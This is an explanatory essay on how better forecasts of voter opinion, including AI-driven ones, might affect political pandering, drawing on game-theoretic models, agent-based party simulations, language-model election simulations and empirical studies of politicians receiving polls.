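*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) assumes that every official knows which policy is best for voters, but some officials don't want what voters want. Suppose 70 percent of officials share voters' values and the rest prefer the opposite policy. If every official chose the policy she preferred, voters would put the chance that an official shares their values at 78 percent after she chose 65 and at 61 percent after she chose 67. A replacement has a 70 percent chance of sharing their values, so voters would keep only officials who chose 65.

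Whether she gives in depends on how much she wants to stay in office. Maskin and Tirole use $\delta$ for the value to her of another term, relative to enacting the policy she prefers now. If $\delta$ is above 1 and voters learn nothing about the results before the election, she chooses 65 whatever the accounts show. Voters then get the right policy 60 percent of the time, the same as with a referendum. With an official who never faced re-election, they would get it 70 percent of the time.

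Minorities can also be harmed. In a version of the model with a majority and a minority, an official who weighs both groups' interests fairly still sides with the majority if she wants office badly enough, even when the policy harms the minority more than it helps the majority.

Now suppose there is a probability $q$ that voters learn before the election whether the decision was right, in which case they keep the official only if it was. An official who chooses 65 when 67 is right survives if voters don't find out, which has probability $1-q$. If she chooses 67, she survives only if they do find out. Pandering raises her chance of re-election by $1-2q$, so she panders only if

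$$\delta(1-2q)>1.$$

At $\delta=2$, this kind of pandering stops once $q$ passes 1/4. If $q$ is above 1/2, it stops however ambitious officials are, and at $\delta=2$ even officials with different values choose the policy that is best for voters. Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because these officials cater to the opinion voters will hold once they know the results. The model predicts harmful pandering on issues like a pension fund that runs out in ten years, because voters learn little about the results before the next election.

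These results are about decisions in office, but Maskin and Tirole also consider promises that a winner has to keep. If candidates will promise anything to win, they pander in both terms. If there are many candidates and they promise only what they believe in, voters can infer that the more common promise is the better policy, since most candidates share the voters' values.

### Two candidates and a bridge

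Heidhues and Lagerlöf (2003), in *Hiding information in electoral competition*, study two candidates who each promise either to build a bridge or not to. The voter wants the bridge only if its cost will be modest. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will be, so building is the popular policy. Each candidate cares only about winning and has a private cost study that is right 80 percent of the time.

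If both candidates follow their studies and make different promises, the voter can infer that the studies had opposite results. Because the studies are equally good, they cancel out, so she returns to her original 60 percent and elects the candidate who promised to build. If the candidates make the same promise, each has an even chance of winning. A candidate whose study shows a high cost therefore does better by promising the bridge anyway. If the candidate expects the rival to be honest, pandering leads to a tie when the rival's study supports the bridge and a win when it doesn't.

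If both candidates always promise to build, the voter gets the right decision 60 percent of the time. One honest candidate would raise that to 80 percent, and both studies together would raise it to 83 percent. The candidates gain nothing, because each still wins half the time. The outcome is stable as long as the voter infers nothing about the cost from an unexpected promise not to build. If she took it as a sign that the candidate's study came out against building, she would elect that candidate.

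Candidates have less incentive to pander when voters have their own information. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (Kartik, Squintani and Tinn, 2012; last revised August 2026) describes a result by Jean-François Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten in its literature review. If voters have good enough private information about the right policy, there are equilibria in which both candidates reveal everything they know. A candidate whose study has unfavorable findings then expects that voters have probably heard bad news too.

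### Why candidates may exaggerate instead

A candidate in the bridge model can only say yes or no. Kartik and colleagues let candidates choose any position on a scale and find that honest candidates are tempted to do the opposite of pandering.

Suppose the retirement age can be any number. Voters' best guess is 65, and their uncertainty has a variance of $v$. Each candidate has a study of the right age, with an independent error that has a variance of $e$. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the results of the two studies, measured in years above 65. An honest candidate promises her best estimate, which lies between voters' guess and her own study:

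$$\frac{v}{v+e}\,s_i .$$

When the two variances are equal, this is half of $s_i$. If candidate A's study gives 68 and candidate B's gives 65, honest platforms are 66.5 and 65. Voters can infer both study results from the platforms. When they combine the two studies with their own guess, the guess gets only a third of the weight, so their best estimate is $(s_A+s_B)/3$ years above 65. In the example it is 66, closer to A's platform than to B's.

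When both candidates offer honest platforms, the one whose platform is further from voters' original guess always wins. Each candidate has moved only halfway from the guess towards her own study, but voters who know both studies want to go further. So a candidate who expects her rival to be honest can raise her chance of winning by overstating what her study shows. Kartik and colleagues call this overstatement *anti-pandering*.

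In the equilibrium they find, each candidate promises

$$\frac{2v}{2v+e}\,s_i ,$$

which is two thirds of $s_i$ when the variances are equal. The midpoint between the platforms is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{3}s_A+\frac{2}{3}s_B\right)=\frac{s_A+s_B}{3},$$

which is exactly voters' best estimate. Both platforms are always the same distance from it, so voters are indifferent and each candidate wins half the time.

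In the example, A promises 67, B promises 65, and voters' estimate is 66. If A promised 68 instead, voters would infer that her study had given 69.5 and raise their estimate to 66.5. The midpoint between the two promises would also rise to 66.5, so she would still have an even chance of winning. Moving closer to B would not help her either.

Candidates can exaggerate even when their evidence is as crude as in the bridge model. Suppose the best size for a bridge is somewhere between 0 and 1, voters' best guess is 2/3, and each candidate has a study that favours either a large bridge or a small one, with the probability of "large" equal to the best size. Under one natural assumption about voters' uncertainty, an honest candidate proposes 0.75 after a "large" result and 0.5 after a "small" one. If the two studies disagree, voters' estimate is 0.6, which is closer to 0.5, so the candidate with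 the less expected result, "small", wins. The candidate with the less expected result loses in the original bridge model, so the outcome depends on the range of policies on offer as well as on the evidence.

Candidates follow the same rule about matching signals as in the private polling model, but here their signals are about what the policy will do rather than where the median voter stands. Voters also use each platform as evidence, whereas in the polling model they learn nothing from the platforms. Because voters' values are fixed and known, voters need no protection against a late shift in opinion, and exaggeration only makes the winning platform less accurate.

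### How much voters learn from two candidates

The next table compares several ways that candidates and voters could behave when both variances are 1. Each loss is the average squared distance between the winning platform and the right retirement age, and "stable" means that no candidate would gain by changing her behaviour.

| What candidates and voters do | Average loss | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
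| Both candidates ignore their studies and promise 65 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Both exaggerate | 0.56 | Yes |
| Voters always elect the same honest candidate | 0.50 | Yes |
| Both are honest and voters pick the better platform | 0.41 | No |
| Both pander slightly and voters pick the better platform | 0.39 | No |
| Someone sets policy using both studies | 0.33 | No |

Kartik and colleagues prove that voters can't do better in any equilibrium than in the third row, where they use one candidate's information well and ignore the other's. This is because voters see only platforms, so a candidate whose study gives 68 could always promise what she would have promised if it had given 65, and vice versa. Because one candidate's gain is the other's loss, every platform that candidates use must then offer the same chance of winning, whatever the candidate's study shows. Candidates with different studies also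 expect different platforms from their rivals. If those expectations vary enough, every platform can offer all of them the same chance of winning only if that chance is also the same against every rival platform.

Either one candidate always wins, or voters are always indifferent. In both cases, voters would do just as well by choosing one candidate in advance. In the example with two bridge promises, they can get the right decision at most 80 percent of the time, although a decision based on both studies would be right 83 percent of the time.

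A little pandering would help voters because honest candidates suffer from a winner's curse. Voters elect the candidate whose study gave the more extreme result, and that result is probably too extreme. To allow for this, a candidate whose study gives 68 would promise about 66.4 instead of 66.5, and one whose study gives 66 would promise about 65.4 instead of 65.5. But neither would keep doing this, because the more extreme platform still wins, so each gains by making hers more extreme.

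The limit depends on the two candidates' studies being informative about each other. If the candidates investigate unrelated matters, voters can do better, and Kartik and colleagues construct an example in which voters get the right policy every time. Voters may also do better if one candidate announces a platform first, because the second could then combine her rival's information with her own and win with the best possible platform. The limit applies to candidates who care only, or almost only, about winning. Candidates who care strongly about policy and have values close to voters' can reveal more.

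The prediction that candidates exaggerate is less secure than the limit. The same model has an equilibrium in which both candidates promise 65, and another in which only one candidate's platform matters. Exaggeration also requires voters to infer from each candidate's promise what she has read. Real voters may instead dismiss a surprising promise because it conflicts with what they already believe. Kartik and colleagues cite work by Antony Millner, Hélène Ollivier and Leo Simon showing that this confirmation bias can reduce anti-pandering.

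### What better forecasts of voters' beliefs would do

None of these models includes an AI system, and in all of them candidates already know what voters believe. The effects of a better forecast are therefore inferred from the models by considering what would change if candidates started out unsure which policy was popular.

In Maskin and Tirole's discussion of polls, an official who badly wants to stay in office will pay to find out what voters believe, which wastes money from society's point of view. She is also less willing than an unelected official to pay for research into what a policy would do, because she could lose her job by acting on the results. Maskin and Tirole add that this may overstate the case against elections, because they assume that learning what the public believes does not help an official find the right policy.

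Their condition for pandering can be extended to show how accurate a forecast has to be. Suppose an official who shares voters' values has a forecast of which policy is popular, and it is correct with probability $r$. The forecast is that voters prefer 65, but she knows that 67 is right. If voters won't learn the results in time, following the forecast raises her chance of re-election from $1-r$ to $r$, so she panders if $\delta(2r-1)>1$. At $\delta=2$, she does what she thinks best if the forecast is correct 70 percent of the time, but panders if it is correct 80 percent of the time. If voters have a 10 percent chance of learning the results in time, she panders only if the forecast is correct more than 83 percent of the time. Better forecasts of opinion therefore increase pandering, and faster feedback on results offsets some of the increase.

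In the bridge model, the threshold is lower because candidates don't care about policy. If neither candidate has any idea which way voters lean, both may as well follow their studies. Once a shared forecast is even slightly more accurate than a coin toss, each does better by promising whichever policy is forecast to be popular.

A better forecast has mixed effects on an incumbent who wants to look competent. She can identify the safe choice more reliably, which encourages pandering. But if the forecast also shows that she is far ahead of her challenger, she can choose the unpopular policy and still expect to win.

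When candidates exaggerate, a better forecast of voters' beliefs makes much less difference. With equal variances, voters' original guess makes up only a third of each platform. If both candidates learned that voters' guess was 64 instead of 65, each would lower their platform by a third of a year, and the gap between the platforms would stay the same. Voters would still get no more than one candidate's information.

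Better forecasts of policy effects would help voters more. If AI cut the error variance of both candidates' studies to a quarter, voters' average loss in the exaggerating equilibrium would fall from 0.56 to 0.21. The average gap between the platforms would fall from about 0.75 years to 0.50.

All of this assumes that candidates know more about policy than voters do. In McMurray's model, each voter has a small piece of evidence about the best policy. Candidates have none, but each reasons that if she wins, it will be because voters' evidence favoured her side, so she moves away from the centre. In large elections the better platform nearly always wins, even if it is extreme, and candidates' platforms stay well apart even when they badly want to win. If a forecast captured the evidence behind voters' opinions, candidates could use it to learn which policy was probably right, and not only to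 pander.

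## Simulated parties that search for votes with polls

The median voter theorem applies only when policy fits on a single line, but real platforms cover many issues. Usually no platform then beats all the others, so a campaign has no fixed target even with a perfect forecast. Since the early 1990s, political scientists have used computer simulations to see where parties end up if they search for votes anyway.

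### A cycle of winning platforms

Suppose an electorate consists of three equal groups who care about childcare and public transport, with spending on each measured from 0 to 10. Pensioners want (2, 2), meaning 2 for childcare and 2 for transport. Families want (8, 2) and commuters want (5, 8). Everyone votes for the nearer platform. A rival can beat a platform of (5, 2), even though it matches the median on both issues.

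| New platform | Platform it beats | Who prefers the new platform |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (5, 2) | Pensioners and commuters |
| (9, 9) | (1, 4) | Families and commuters |
| (5, 0) | (9, 9) | Pensioners and families |
| (5, 2) | (5, 0) | Everyone |

Three challengers in a row each win two thirds of the vote, but every group likes the third challenger's platform less than the original one. A fourth challenger could then win by proposing the original platform again.

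Other electorates have the same problem. *Political Parties and Electoral Landscapes* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1993) summarises the main results. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that an unbeatable platform exists on several issues only if voters' preferences are spread symmetrically around it, which is a severe restriction. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that without such a platform, a series of majority votes can generally lead to any platform. Norman Schofield added in 1978 that each step can be small. A fully informed challenger can therefore always beat an incumbent, and a perfect forecast helps whichever candidate chooses a platform last.

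Competition should still rule out some platforms. In the example, a candidate who wants to win has no reason to choose (5, 0), because every group prefers (5, 2). This means that (5, 2) beats everything that (5, 0) beats, and anything that beats (5, 2) also beats (5, 0). In general, platform $x$ *covers* platform $y$ if $x$ beats $y$ and every platform that beats $x$ also beats $y$. A candidate at $y$ can then move to $x$ without losing to any platform that $y$ beats. The platforms that no other platform covers make up the *uncovered set*, and two candidates who reason this way will both stay inside it.

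The uncovered set is usually a central region, so candidates may cycle within it without drifting to the extremes. McKelvey found a limit on its size in 1986, which is tighter when voters' preferences are more symmetric. In a lopsided electorate, the set can be large. A party would also have to compare a huge number of platforms to find out which belong to the set.

### Two parties with limited polling

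*Adaptive Parties in Spatial Elections* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1992) simulates parties that know voters only through polls and improve their platforms by trial and error. In this version, a party can poll every voter. The 1993 version is closer to a real campaign because parties can poll only a sample of voters.

It has 2,501 voters and ten issues with nine possible positions each, which gives about 3.5 billion platforms. Each voter has a favourite position on every issue and gives the issue a weight of 0, 1 or 2. Her dissatisfaction with a platform is the squared distance from her favourite position on each issue, multiplied by the issue's weight and added up. She votes for the party that dissatisfies her less. The elections run as follows:

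1. Both parties start with random platforms, and one of them becomes the incumbent.
2. The incumbent keeps its platform. The challenger tests changes to its own with polls of 251 randomly chosen voters.
3. The challenger adopts the version that it expects to win the most votes, and everyone votes.
4. The winner becomes the incumbent for the next election, and the loser starts searching again from its current platform.

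Kollman and colleagues gave challengers three ways to search. A *hill-climbing* party tests one small random change at a time and keeps the change if it polls better, much as a campaign fine-tunes its positions with focus groups. In the main results, it gets 40 tests per election. A party using *random search* tests many platforms near its own and picks the best. A party using a *genetic algorithm* starts with a collection of platforms similar to its own and copies the ones that do best against the incumbent. It then swaps positions between the copies, makes a few random changes and repeats the process. Kollman and colleagues compare this to a party's internal debates and primaries.

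All three methods led to moderate platforms. By the fourth election, the winning platform was always in the top 1 percent of all platforms, ranked by voters' total dissatisfaction. The parties still kept some distance from each other, often took positions away from the median on particular issues, and kept moving around the central region. Parties that tried to stay close to their original ideals after winning behaved in much the same way.

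Challengers won almost every time in the first election, but only about a quarter of the time by the tenth. McKelvey's theorem implies that a winning platform nearly always exists, but a party with 40 tests and 3.5 billion options often fails to find one. Incumbents therefore gained an advantage that nobody had programmed into the model.

The difficulty of the search depends on which issues voters care about most. If they care most about issues where their own views are moderate, a party's votes rise fairly smoothly as its platform moves towards the centre, so the parties get there quickly and end up close together. If they care most about issues where their views are extreme, a platform can win more votes than any similar platform and still be far from the best. Hill-climbing parties often get stuck on such platforms. Genetic algorithms do better because they combine parts of several good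 platforms.

Predictive AI could weaken the incumbent's advantage by letting campaigns test millions of platforms on simulated voters, which would presumably help them find a winning one more often. Kollman and colleagues saw no qualitative change when they varied the length of campaigns from 10 to 100 units of polling, but that range is tiny compared with the number of platforms. If the forecast is imperfect, the platform that scores best out of millions may do so because of the forecast's mistakes.

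### Rules of thumb for several parties

With more than two parties, the best strategy is hard even to describe. Laver (2005), in *Policy and the Dynamics of Political Competition*, gave each party a simple rule instead. A *Sticker* never changes its platform. An *Aggregator* adopts the average position of its current supporters. A *Predator* moves towards the largest party. A *Hunter* repeats its last move if that move gained votes, and otherwise moves in a new random direction. Of the three types that move, Hunters need the least information, since they use only their own share of the vote.

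James Fowler and Michael Laver then invited other scholars to submit rules for a tournament, which they published in 2008. In the code for the basic version (Fowler 2006, *The Tournament of Party Strategies*), there are by default 1,000 voters with views on two issues, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. In each period, voters support the nearest party, and every party sees the results and adjusts its platform according to its rule. Hunters and Predators move by at most 0.05, which is a twentieth of a standard deviation of voters' views on one issue. Every tenth period is an election. A party that gets less than 10 percent in two elections in a row disappears, and a new party enters at a random position after each election.

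Good Authority's *A tournament of party strategies* reports that 16 of the 25 submitted rules did worse than Sticker, under which a party never moves. Hunter was the best of Laver's four rules. Successful parties tended to stand about one standard deviation from the centre, which is closer to it than about 60 percent of voters are. Rules that aimed for the centre did much worse, and so did Aggregator, which put parties further out. Large moves between elections also tended to fail.

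A party using the winning rule, submitted by Kevin Quinn, made almost no attempt to find out what voters wanted. It made tiny random moves as long as it had enough votes to survive. If it fell below that threshold, it moved right next to a randomly chosen party that was above it and took some of that party's voters. The tiny moves had a distinctive size, which let parties with the same rule recognise each other and avoid targeting each other. When Fowler and Laver let successful rules become more common, this rule's lead grew.

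Quinn's rule depends on other parties using rules it can exploit. If every party used Quinn's rule, a failing party would have nobody it was allowed to copy. Fowler and Laver warn that their conclusions depend heavily on which rules people submitted.

### Why two parties meet and several stay apart

A central position helps a party against one rival but can leave it with few votes when it has a rival on each side. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and parties stand at 0.4 and 0.6. Each gets half the vote and can gain by moving inward. If a third party enters at 0.5, it gets only 10 percent, the voters between 0.45 and 0.55. Small moves don't help, because it loses on one side what it gains on the other. If it jumps to 0.61, it gets 39.5 percent and leaves the party at 0.6 with 10.5 percent. That party then has a reason to jump outward too.

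Campbell and Ackland (2026), in *A computational model of spatial politics*, ran this contest with every party using the same search rule. A party tries a small random change to its platform and keeps it if it wins more votes. It occasionally keeps a change that loses votes, but is less likely to do so the larger the loss. With voters spread evenly over two issues, each running from −1 to 1, two parties ended up an average of 0.02 from the centre. The average distance was 0.35 with three parties, 0.46 with four and 0.51 with five, compared with about 0.77 for parties placed at random. Several parties usually formed a ring around the centre, and large numbers of parties formed a second ring outside it.

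Two parties can meet in the centre even if few voters are there, so moderate platforms are poor evidence that voters are moderate. In another simulation, most voters belonged to one of two opposing camps because their views on the two issues were correlated. Two parties still took the middle position on both issues, but when there were four parties, two settled near each camp.

Even two parties that follow the same rule can stay apart if the rule has to allow for abstention, as in Wolf and Meir's model. Campbell and Ackland found that two parties separate when distant supporters may stay at home and voters are not too concentrated in the centre. The parties move much further apart if extreme voters also have extra influence as activists. Campbell and Ackland also compared average turnout and polarization in 85 countries, and polarization tended to be higher where turnout was lower. They see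 this as strong support for their model, but the correlation is only −0.22 and could have many other causes.

When all parties share a rule, the result also depends on the rule's goal. A party that wants as many votes as possible often ends up more moderate than its own supporters, because it can count on their votes and look for others. But if all parties are Aggregators, each moves to the middle of its supporters. According to *Governator vs. Hunter and Aggregator*, earlier simulations suggest that this eventually gives voters the best possible representation in the legislature, but the benefit disappears when some parties follow other rules. Such an arrangement might not last, since Aggregators did poorly in the tournament against rivals who were chasing votes.

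### Candidates who copy past winners

A campaign can also skip the search and copy what worked before. In *Replicating Electoral Success* (Tomlinson, Namjoshi and colleagues, 2024), each candidate adopts the position of a randomly chosen winner from the previous round of elections. Voters are spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, from almost any symmetric starting point, candidates gather at the centre if each election has two to four candidates, but not if it has five or more.

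With two candidates, the one nearer the centre always wins, so positions converge on the centre very quickly. If candidates start evenly spread, half of them are outside the middle half of the line. That share falls to 25 percent among the winners of the first round, about 6 percent in the second and 0.4 percent in the third.

To see why the pattern breaks at five candidates, suppose they are all in the middle half of the line. A candidate with rivals on both sides gets half the gap between those rivals, which is less than a quarter of the vote. The leftmost and rightmost candidates each get more than a quarter, so one of them wins. A candidate at the centre can therefore win only if all her rivals are on the same side of her. Copying makes a position more common only if that position wins more often than average.

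| Candidates | Chance that a central candidate wins | Average candidate's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 1/16 | 1/6 |

With four candidates, the centre gives candidates no advantage or disadvantage. They still converge on it, but slowly, moving ever closer from both sides. With five, central candidates disappear. In simulations with 100,000 elections per round, races with five, six or seven candidates tended to produce two clusters, at about 1/4 and 3/4, although with six or seven this was sensitive to chance differences between the two sides. The four-candidate limit on convergence also held when a few candidates chose positions at random, and in simulations with other distributions of voters.

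Three copiers thus gather at the centre, whereas three of Campbell and Ackland's vote-seekers would spread out, so the outcome does not depend only on the number of parties. If campaigns relied on AI models trained mainly on past winners, they might behave more like copiers. Platforms in a race with three or four candidates could then converge, when they would have stayed apart if the campaigns had searched directly for votes.

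### Language models that write platforms

A few recent simulations replace fixed rules with language models. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays workers who earn money, pay tax and vote on who sets the tax rates. Before each vote, candidates publish a tax schedule and their reasoning. In one example, a candidate plans to win over company founders with lower rates in the middle brackets and expects teachers to accept a small rise at the top.

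In a society of three workers, two repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every tax year, and each new leader reset the tax schedule. Total welfare jumped when a good policy happened to win and drifted when a bad one did.

The constant turnover resembles the cycles that McKelvey's theorem allows, since taxes can divide a population in many ways. But the simulation can't show that such cycles caused the turnover, because a language model's answers also vary at random and the candidates may have made mistakes. The pair's long hold on power fits the theory less well, because if taxes can favour any two of the three workers, the excluded one can usually offer one of the pair a better deal. All the agents ran on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model that is weak by 2026 standards.

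*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger simulation that uses language models as voters under the electoral rules of seven countries. Its voters can change their minds after seeing a poll, but the parties' platforms stay fixed.

### Voters who change and moves that cost something

Nearly all of these simulations keep voters' preferences fixed, although most scholars in the field accept that the distribution of voters' views changes over time (Geyer and Mellacher 2024). Fixed preferences suit a study of how parties find votes, but they rule out persuasion and platforms that follow changes in voters' preferences.

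*Candidate Voter Dynamics* (2025) simulates two candidates and their voters changing position at the same time. If voters are loyal enough, the candidates quickly meet. If they are less loyal, the candidates first approach each other and then turn away as the electorate polarizes. In another run with slightly more open-minded voters, a larger group forms in the centre, and the left-wing candidate moves back towards it. Small differences in voter behaviour can therefore decide whether platforms end up converging, even if the candidates search for votes in the same way.

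The simulations also let parties change their platforms without penalty. Kollman and colleagues limit parties to small changes, partly because voters may distrust a party that moves quickly, but a party that stays within the limit loses nothing by reversing itself. Downs thought that a party would damage its credibility by jumping past a rival. When Campbell and Ackland banned such jumps in a contest between three parties on one issue, the parties' average distance from the centre rose from 0.34 to 0.43.

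A penalty for changing platforms would hurt a Hunter more than a party that tests its ideas in private polls or on a model of the electorate. A Hunter learns only by changing its real platform and watching its vote, so it would incur the penalty for every failed experiment, while the other party would incur it only for the changes it adopts. Hunter's success in the tournament may therefore overstate how well trial and error works for a real party and understate the value of a forecast.

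## What politicians did when they received accurate polls

Simulated parties adopt any change that polls better, but a real politician may never look at the poll, or may read it and change nothing. Several researchers have given politicians accurate information about voters, or found out when they received it, and recorded how they responded. These researchers used ordinary surveys, not AI, and mostly studied people already in office, so their evidence is about votes, speeches and opinions, and only indirectly about platforms.

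### How wrong politicians are to begin with

An accurate poll can correct only those politicians who misjudge voters. Broockman and Skovron (2018) found in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* that many do. In 2012 and 2014 they surveyed American state legislators and candidates for the same seats, and received 3,765 responses. Each politician estimated what percentage of people in the district agreed with statements on issues such as abortion and gun control.

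Broockman and Skovron compared these guesses with a 2014 national survey of 56,200 people. Few respondents lived in any one district, so one of their methods used the whole survey to predict the views of each type of resident, then weighted those predictions by each type's share of the district's population in the census. This method, called multilevel regression and poststratification, is a predictive model of the electorate that political scientists were using long before language models.

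In the average district, 56.6 percent of residents supported same-sex marriage, but politicians estimated 49.6 percent. On background checks for gun buyers, they overestimated support for the conservative position by about 36 points. In 2012, about 9 percent of people in the average district wanted to abolish all federal welfare programs, but politicians thought nearly 32 percent did.

Politicians could tell a liberal district from a conservative one, but they placed both too far to the right. Democrats did this on almost every issue, and Republicans erred by much more. Most Democrats thought their constituents favoured same-sex marriage once real support reached about 55 percent, while Republicans didn't think so until it passed 70 percent. In a district with 62 percent support, a typical Democrat and a typical Republican would therefore both have believed most voters agreed with their party,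 so they could have taken opposite positions even if they were equally keen to win votes.

The partisan gap also appeared between candidates running against each other in the same district, so faulty survey estimates cannot explain it. The private polling model leaves out party-based errors, because its candidates' mistakes are random and unrelated to party. If party-based errors are keeping rivals' platforms apart, an accurate forecast could bring the platforms closer without any change in what the candidates want.

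The most likely reason politicians misjudge voters' views is that they hear from an unrepresentative group of people. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. Politicians also assume that voters think as they do. Pereira surveyed Swedish members of parliament six times for *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* and found that their beliefs about voters leaned towards the views of privileged voters and towards their own.

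Only about a fifth of the politicians whom Broockman and Skovron invited in 2014 responded, although their districts were similar to those of the politicians who didn't. The rightward error may also be specific to the Obama years, when conservative groups were unusually active at town halls and on the phone. Broockman and Skovron thought the error could shrink or reverse after protests against Donald Trump.

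### A budget vote in New Mexico

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals, which included a one-time tax rebate. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

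This is the best evidence that information about voters can change a policy decision, because it comes from a randomized experiment and real votes. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to be more responsive than they normally manage to be. But New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so at most 56 received the results, and they voted in a single session on a matter that attracted little attention. Some may also have discussed their results with colleagues who had not received any, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect.

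A legislator who votes differently after seeing a poll isn't necessarily giving polls special weight. Broockman and Skovron cite experiments by Daniel Bergan and a colleague in which messages from constituents also changed legislators' votes, and a few dozen phone calls could be enough. A few dozen callers are a poor sample of a district, so the willingness to listen that makes legislators respond to a good survey may also have distorted their picture of their voters in the first place.

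### A website that few legislators opened

Kalla and Porter (2020) tried to correct such distortions on a larger scale in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*. They estimated opinion in 2,346 state legislative districts on eight prominent issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and the repeal of Obamacare. They put the estimates on a website, tested it with current and former legislators, and invited all 2,346 legislators to log in. In the invitations, they explained that the data came from a large, publicly funded study with no partisan sponsor.

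In Kalla and Porter's first study, 11 percent of the politicians had looked at the polls after three rounds of emails and one of phone calls. Fourteen percent of Democrats logged in but only 8 percent of Republicans, even though Republicans had made larger errors in the earlier surveys. When Kalla and Porter repeated the experiment, only 2.3 percent of the politicians looked.

Each legislator who logged in saw results for four of the eight issues, chosen at random. Some saw figures for their own district, and others saw only figures for their part of the country, from which they could learn little about their own voters. At least two weeks later, another academic asked the legislators to estimate opinion in their districts.

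| What the website gave the legislator on an issue | Average error in estimating district opinion |
|---|---|
| District figures | 17.5 points |
| Regional figures only | 15.8 points |
| Nothing | 17.9 points |

Legislators who had seen their own district's figures were no more accurate about district opinion than those who hadn't, and the votes they said they would cast did not move closer to it.

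The second part of this finding is much weaker than the first. Of the roughly 258 legislators who logged in, 22 percent, or fewer than 60 people, answered the later survey. The experiment could reliably detect a fall in the average error from 18 points to 11, but the results are compatible with an improvement of up to 6 points, a third of the original error. Some legislators may also have learned the figures and then forgotten them. The low interest is harder to dismiss, because the data were free and the researchers tried to make them credible.

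Two thirds of the legislators who answered said that, if they had polling information, they would be more likely to follow their constituents' preferences than to try to change them, but most of their colleagues had just ignored such information.

### What German ministers said after reading their polls

The German government's press office commissions private opinion research, and during Angela Merkel's second term it spent about two million euros a year on roughly 150 surveys. Malte Spitz, a Green politician, sued for access to the reports, and he and two journalists eventually copied 125 of them, more than 10,000 pages. Hager and Hilbig (2020) used these reports in *Does Public Opinion Affect Political Speech?* to find out whether ministers spoke differently after reading them.

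Each report listed the date the press office sent it to the cabinet. Hager and Hilbig compared speeches, press releases and articles from the 22 days before that date with those from the 22 days after. The comparison works if nothing else changed at the same time. This assumption is plausible because fieldwork and tendering made the dates hard to plan, and reports did not cluster before elections or parliamentary sessions.

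After a report arrived, government texts on its topic became more similar to it. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity rose by 0.014 from an average of 0.126, or about a tenth, but the effect faded within weeks. When Hager and Hilbig reassigned the dates at random 1,000 times, they got an effect that large in only 1.4 percent of cases. They interpret the increase as a change of emphasis, such as a speech on the economy with less about growth and more about taxes.

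Research assistants read pairs of reports and government texts to find out whether ministers also changed their positions. They scored each pair from −3 (the politician strongly disagreed with the public) to 3 (strongly agreed), without knowing which texts came after the reports. Agreement rose by about 0.2 points, equivalent to one text in five moving one point towards majority opinion. The estimate comes from only 214 pairs.

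Even a real increase in agreement can occur without a new policy. In the article's example, a report showed that Germans were worried about energy prices, and six days later a press release described Merkel as sympathetic to people's concerns about electricity prices. Hager and Hilbig measured only speech, so their result does not show whether any law or budget changed.

They also checked members of the opposition, who had not seen the reports. If both sides were reacting to the news, opposition speeches should have changed too. With the same statistical controls, similarity in parliamentary speeches rose by 0.036 for members of the government and 0.019 for the opposition. Only the first increase is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is within the margin of error, so some of the effect could come from events that everyone was discussing.

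### Polls as a guide to wording

Jacobs and Shapiro, in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), argue that American presidents and congressional leaders use polls mainly to sell policies they have already chosen. They call this "simulated responsiveness". According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, politicians hire opinion experts to find the "words, arguments, and symbols" that centrist voters like best, then present the policy in those terms. In the Minnesota Daily article *Professor claims polls manipulate public opinion*, Jacobs calls the idea that polls drive policy "absolutely backwards".

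Their main evidence is Bill Clinton's attempt to introduce national health insurance in 1993 and 1994. In their account, the White House used polls to decide how to present the plan, not what to put in it. The public supported the plan in its early months but then turned decisively against it, and the plan failed.

The case is strong evidence that Clinton didn't simply follow the polls, but weaker evidence that polls had no influence on the policy. While the public supported the plan, a president who followed opinion and one who ignored it could both have proposed it. They should behave differently only after opinion turned, and by then Clinton had committed heavily to the plan and a reversal would have been damaging. A candidate who has not yet announced a platform is freer to respond to polls.

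James Druckman and Lawrence Jacobs reached a related conclusion in *Who Governs?* (2015), using the archives of presidents Johnson, Nixon and Reagan. They argue that these presidents largely ignored most citizens' views on policy and gave more weight to affluent and well-connected people, while encouraging the wider public to think about the president's personality. A private poll can help with all of this, and can identify what a valuable minority wants as easily as what the median voter wants.

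Other historical studies reach conflicting conclusions. Hager and Hilbig cite work by Brandon Rottinghaus that found a close match between presidents' statements and public opinion across nine administrations, and work by Dan Wood and a colleague that found presidents rather unresponsive between 1945 and 2005. Studies that only compare opinion with speeches can't easily show whether presidents follow the public, because a president may have persuaded the public to agree.

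### Why politicians responded in some cases and not in others

The three studies that tracked politicians after they received polls, or had the chance to, differ in several ways at once.

| Study | How the information arrived | Issues | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Nickerson | Researchers gave it to legislators around a vote | A little-noticed budget proposal | Votes |
| Kalla and Porter | Legislators had to log in to a website | Prominent national disputes | Nothing measurable |
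| Hager and Hilbig | The government's own press office sent it | Many, from culture to taxes | Emphasis and stated agreement |

How politicians received the information explains part of the pattern. German ministers received reports that their own government had paid for, and New Mexico's legislators received figures on a question they had to decide. The legislators in Kalla and Porter's study got an unexpected email about eight issues, and most had no upcoming vote on any of those issues.

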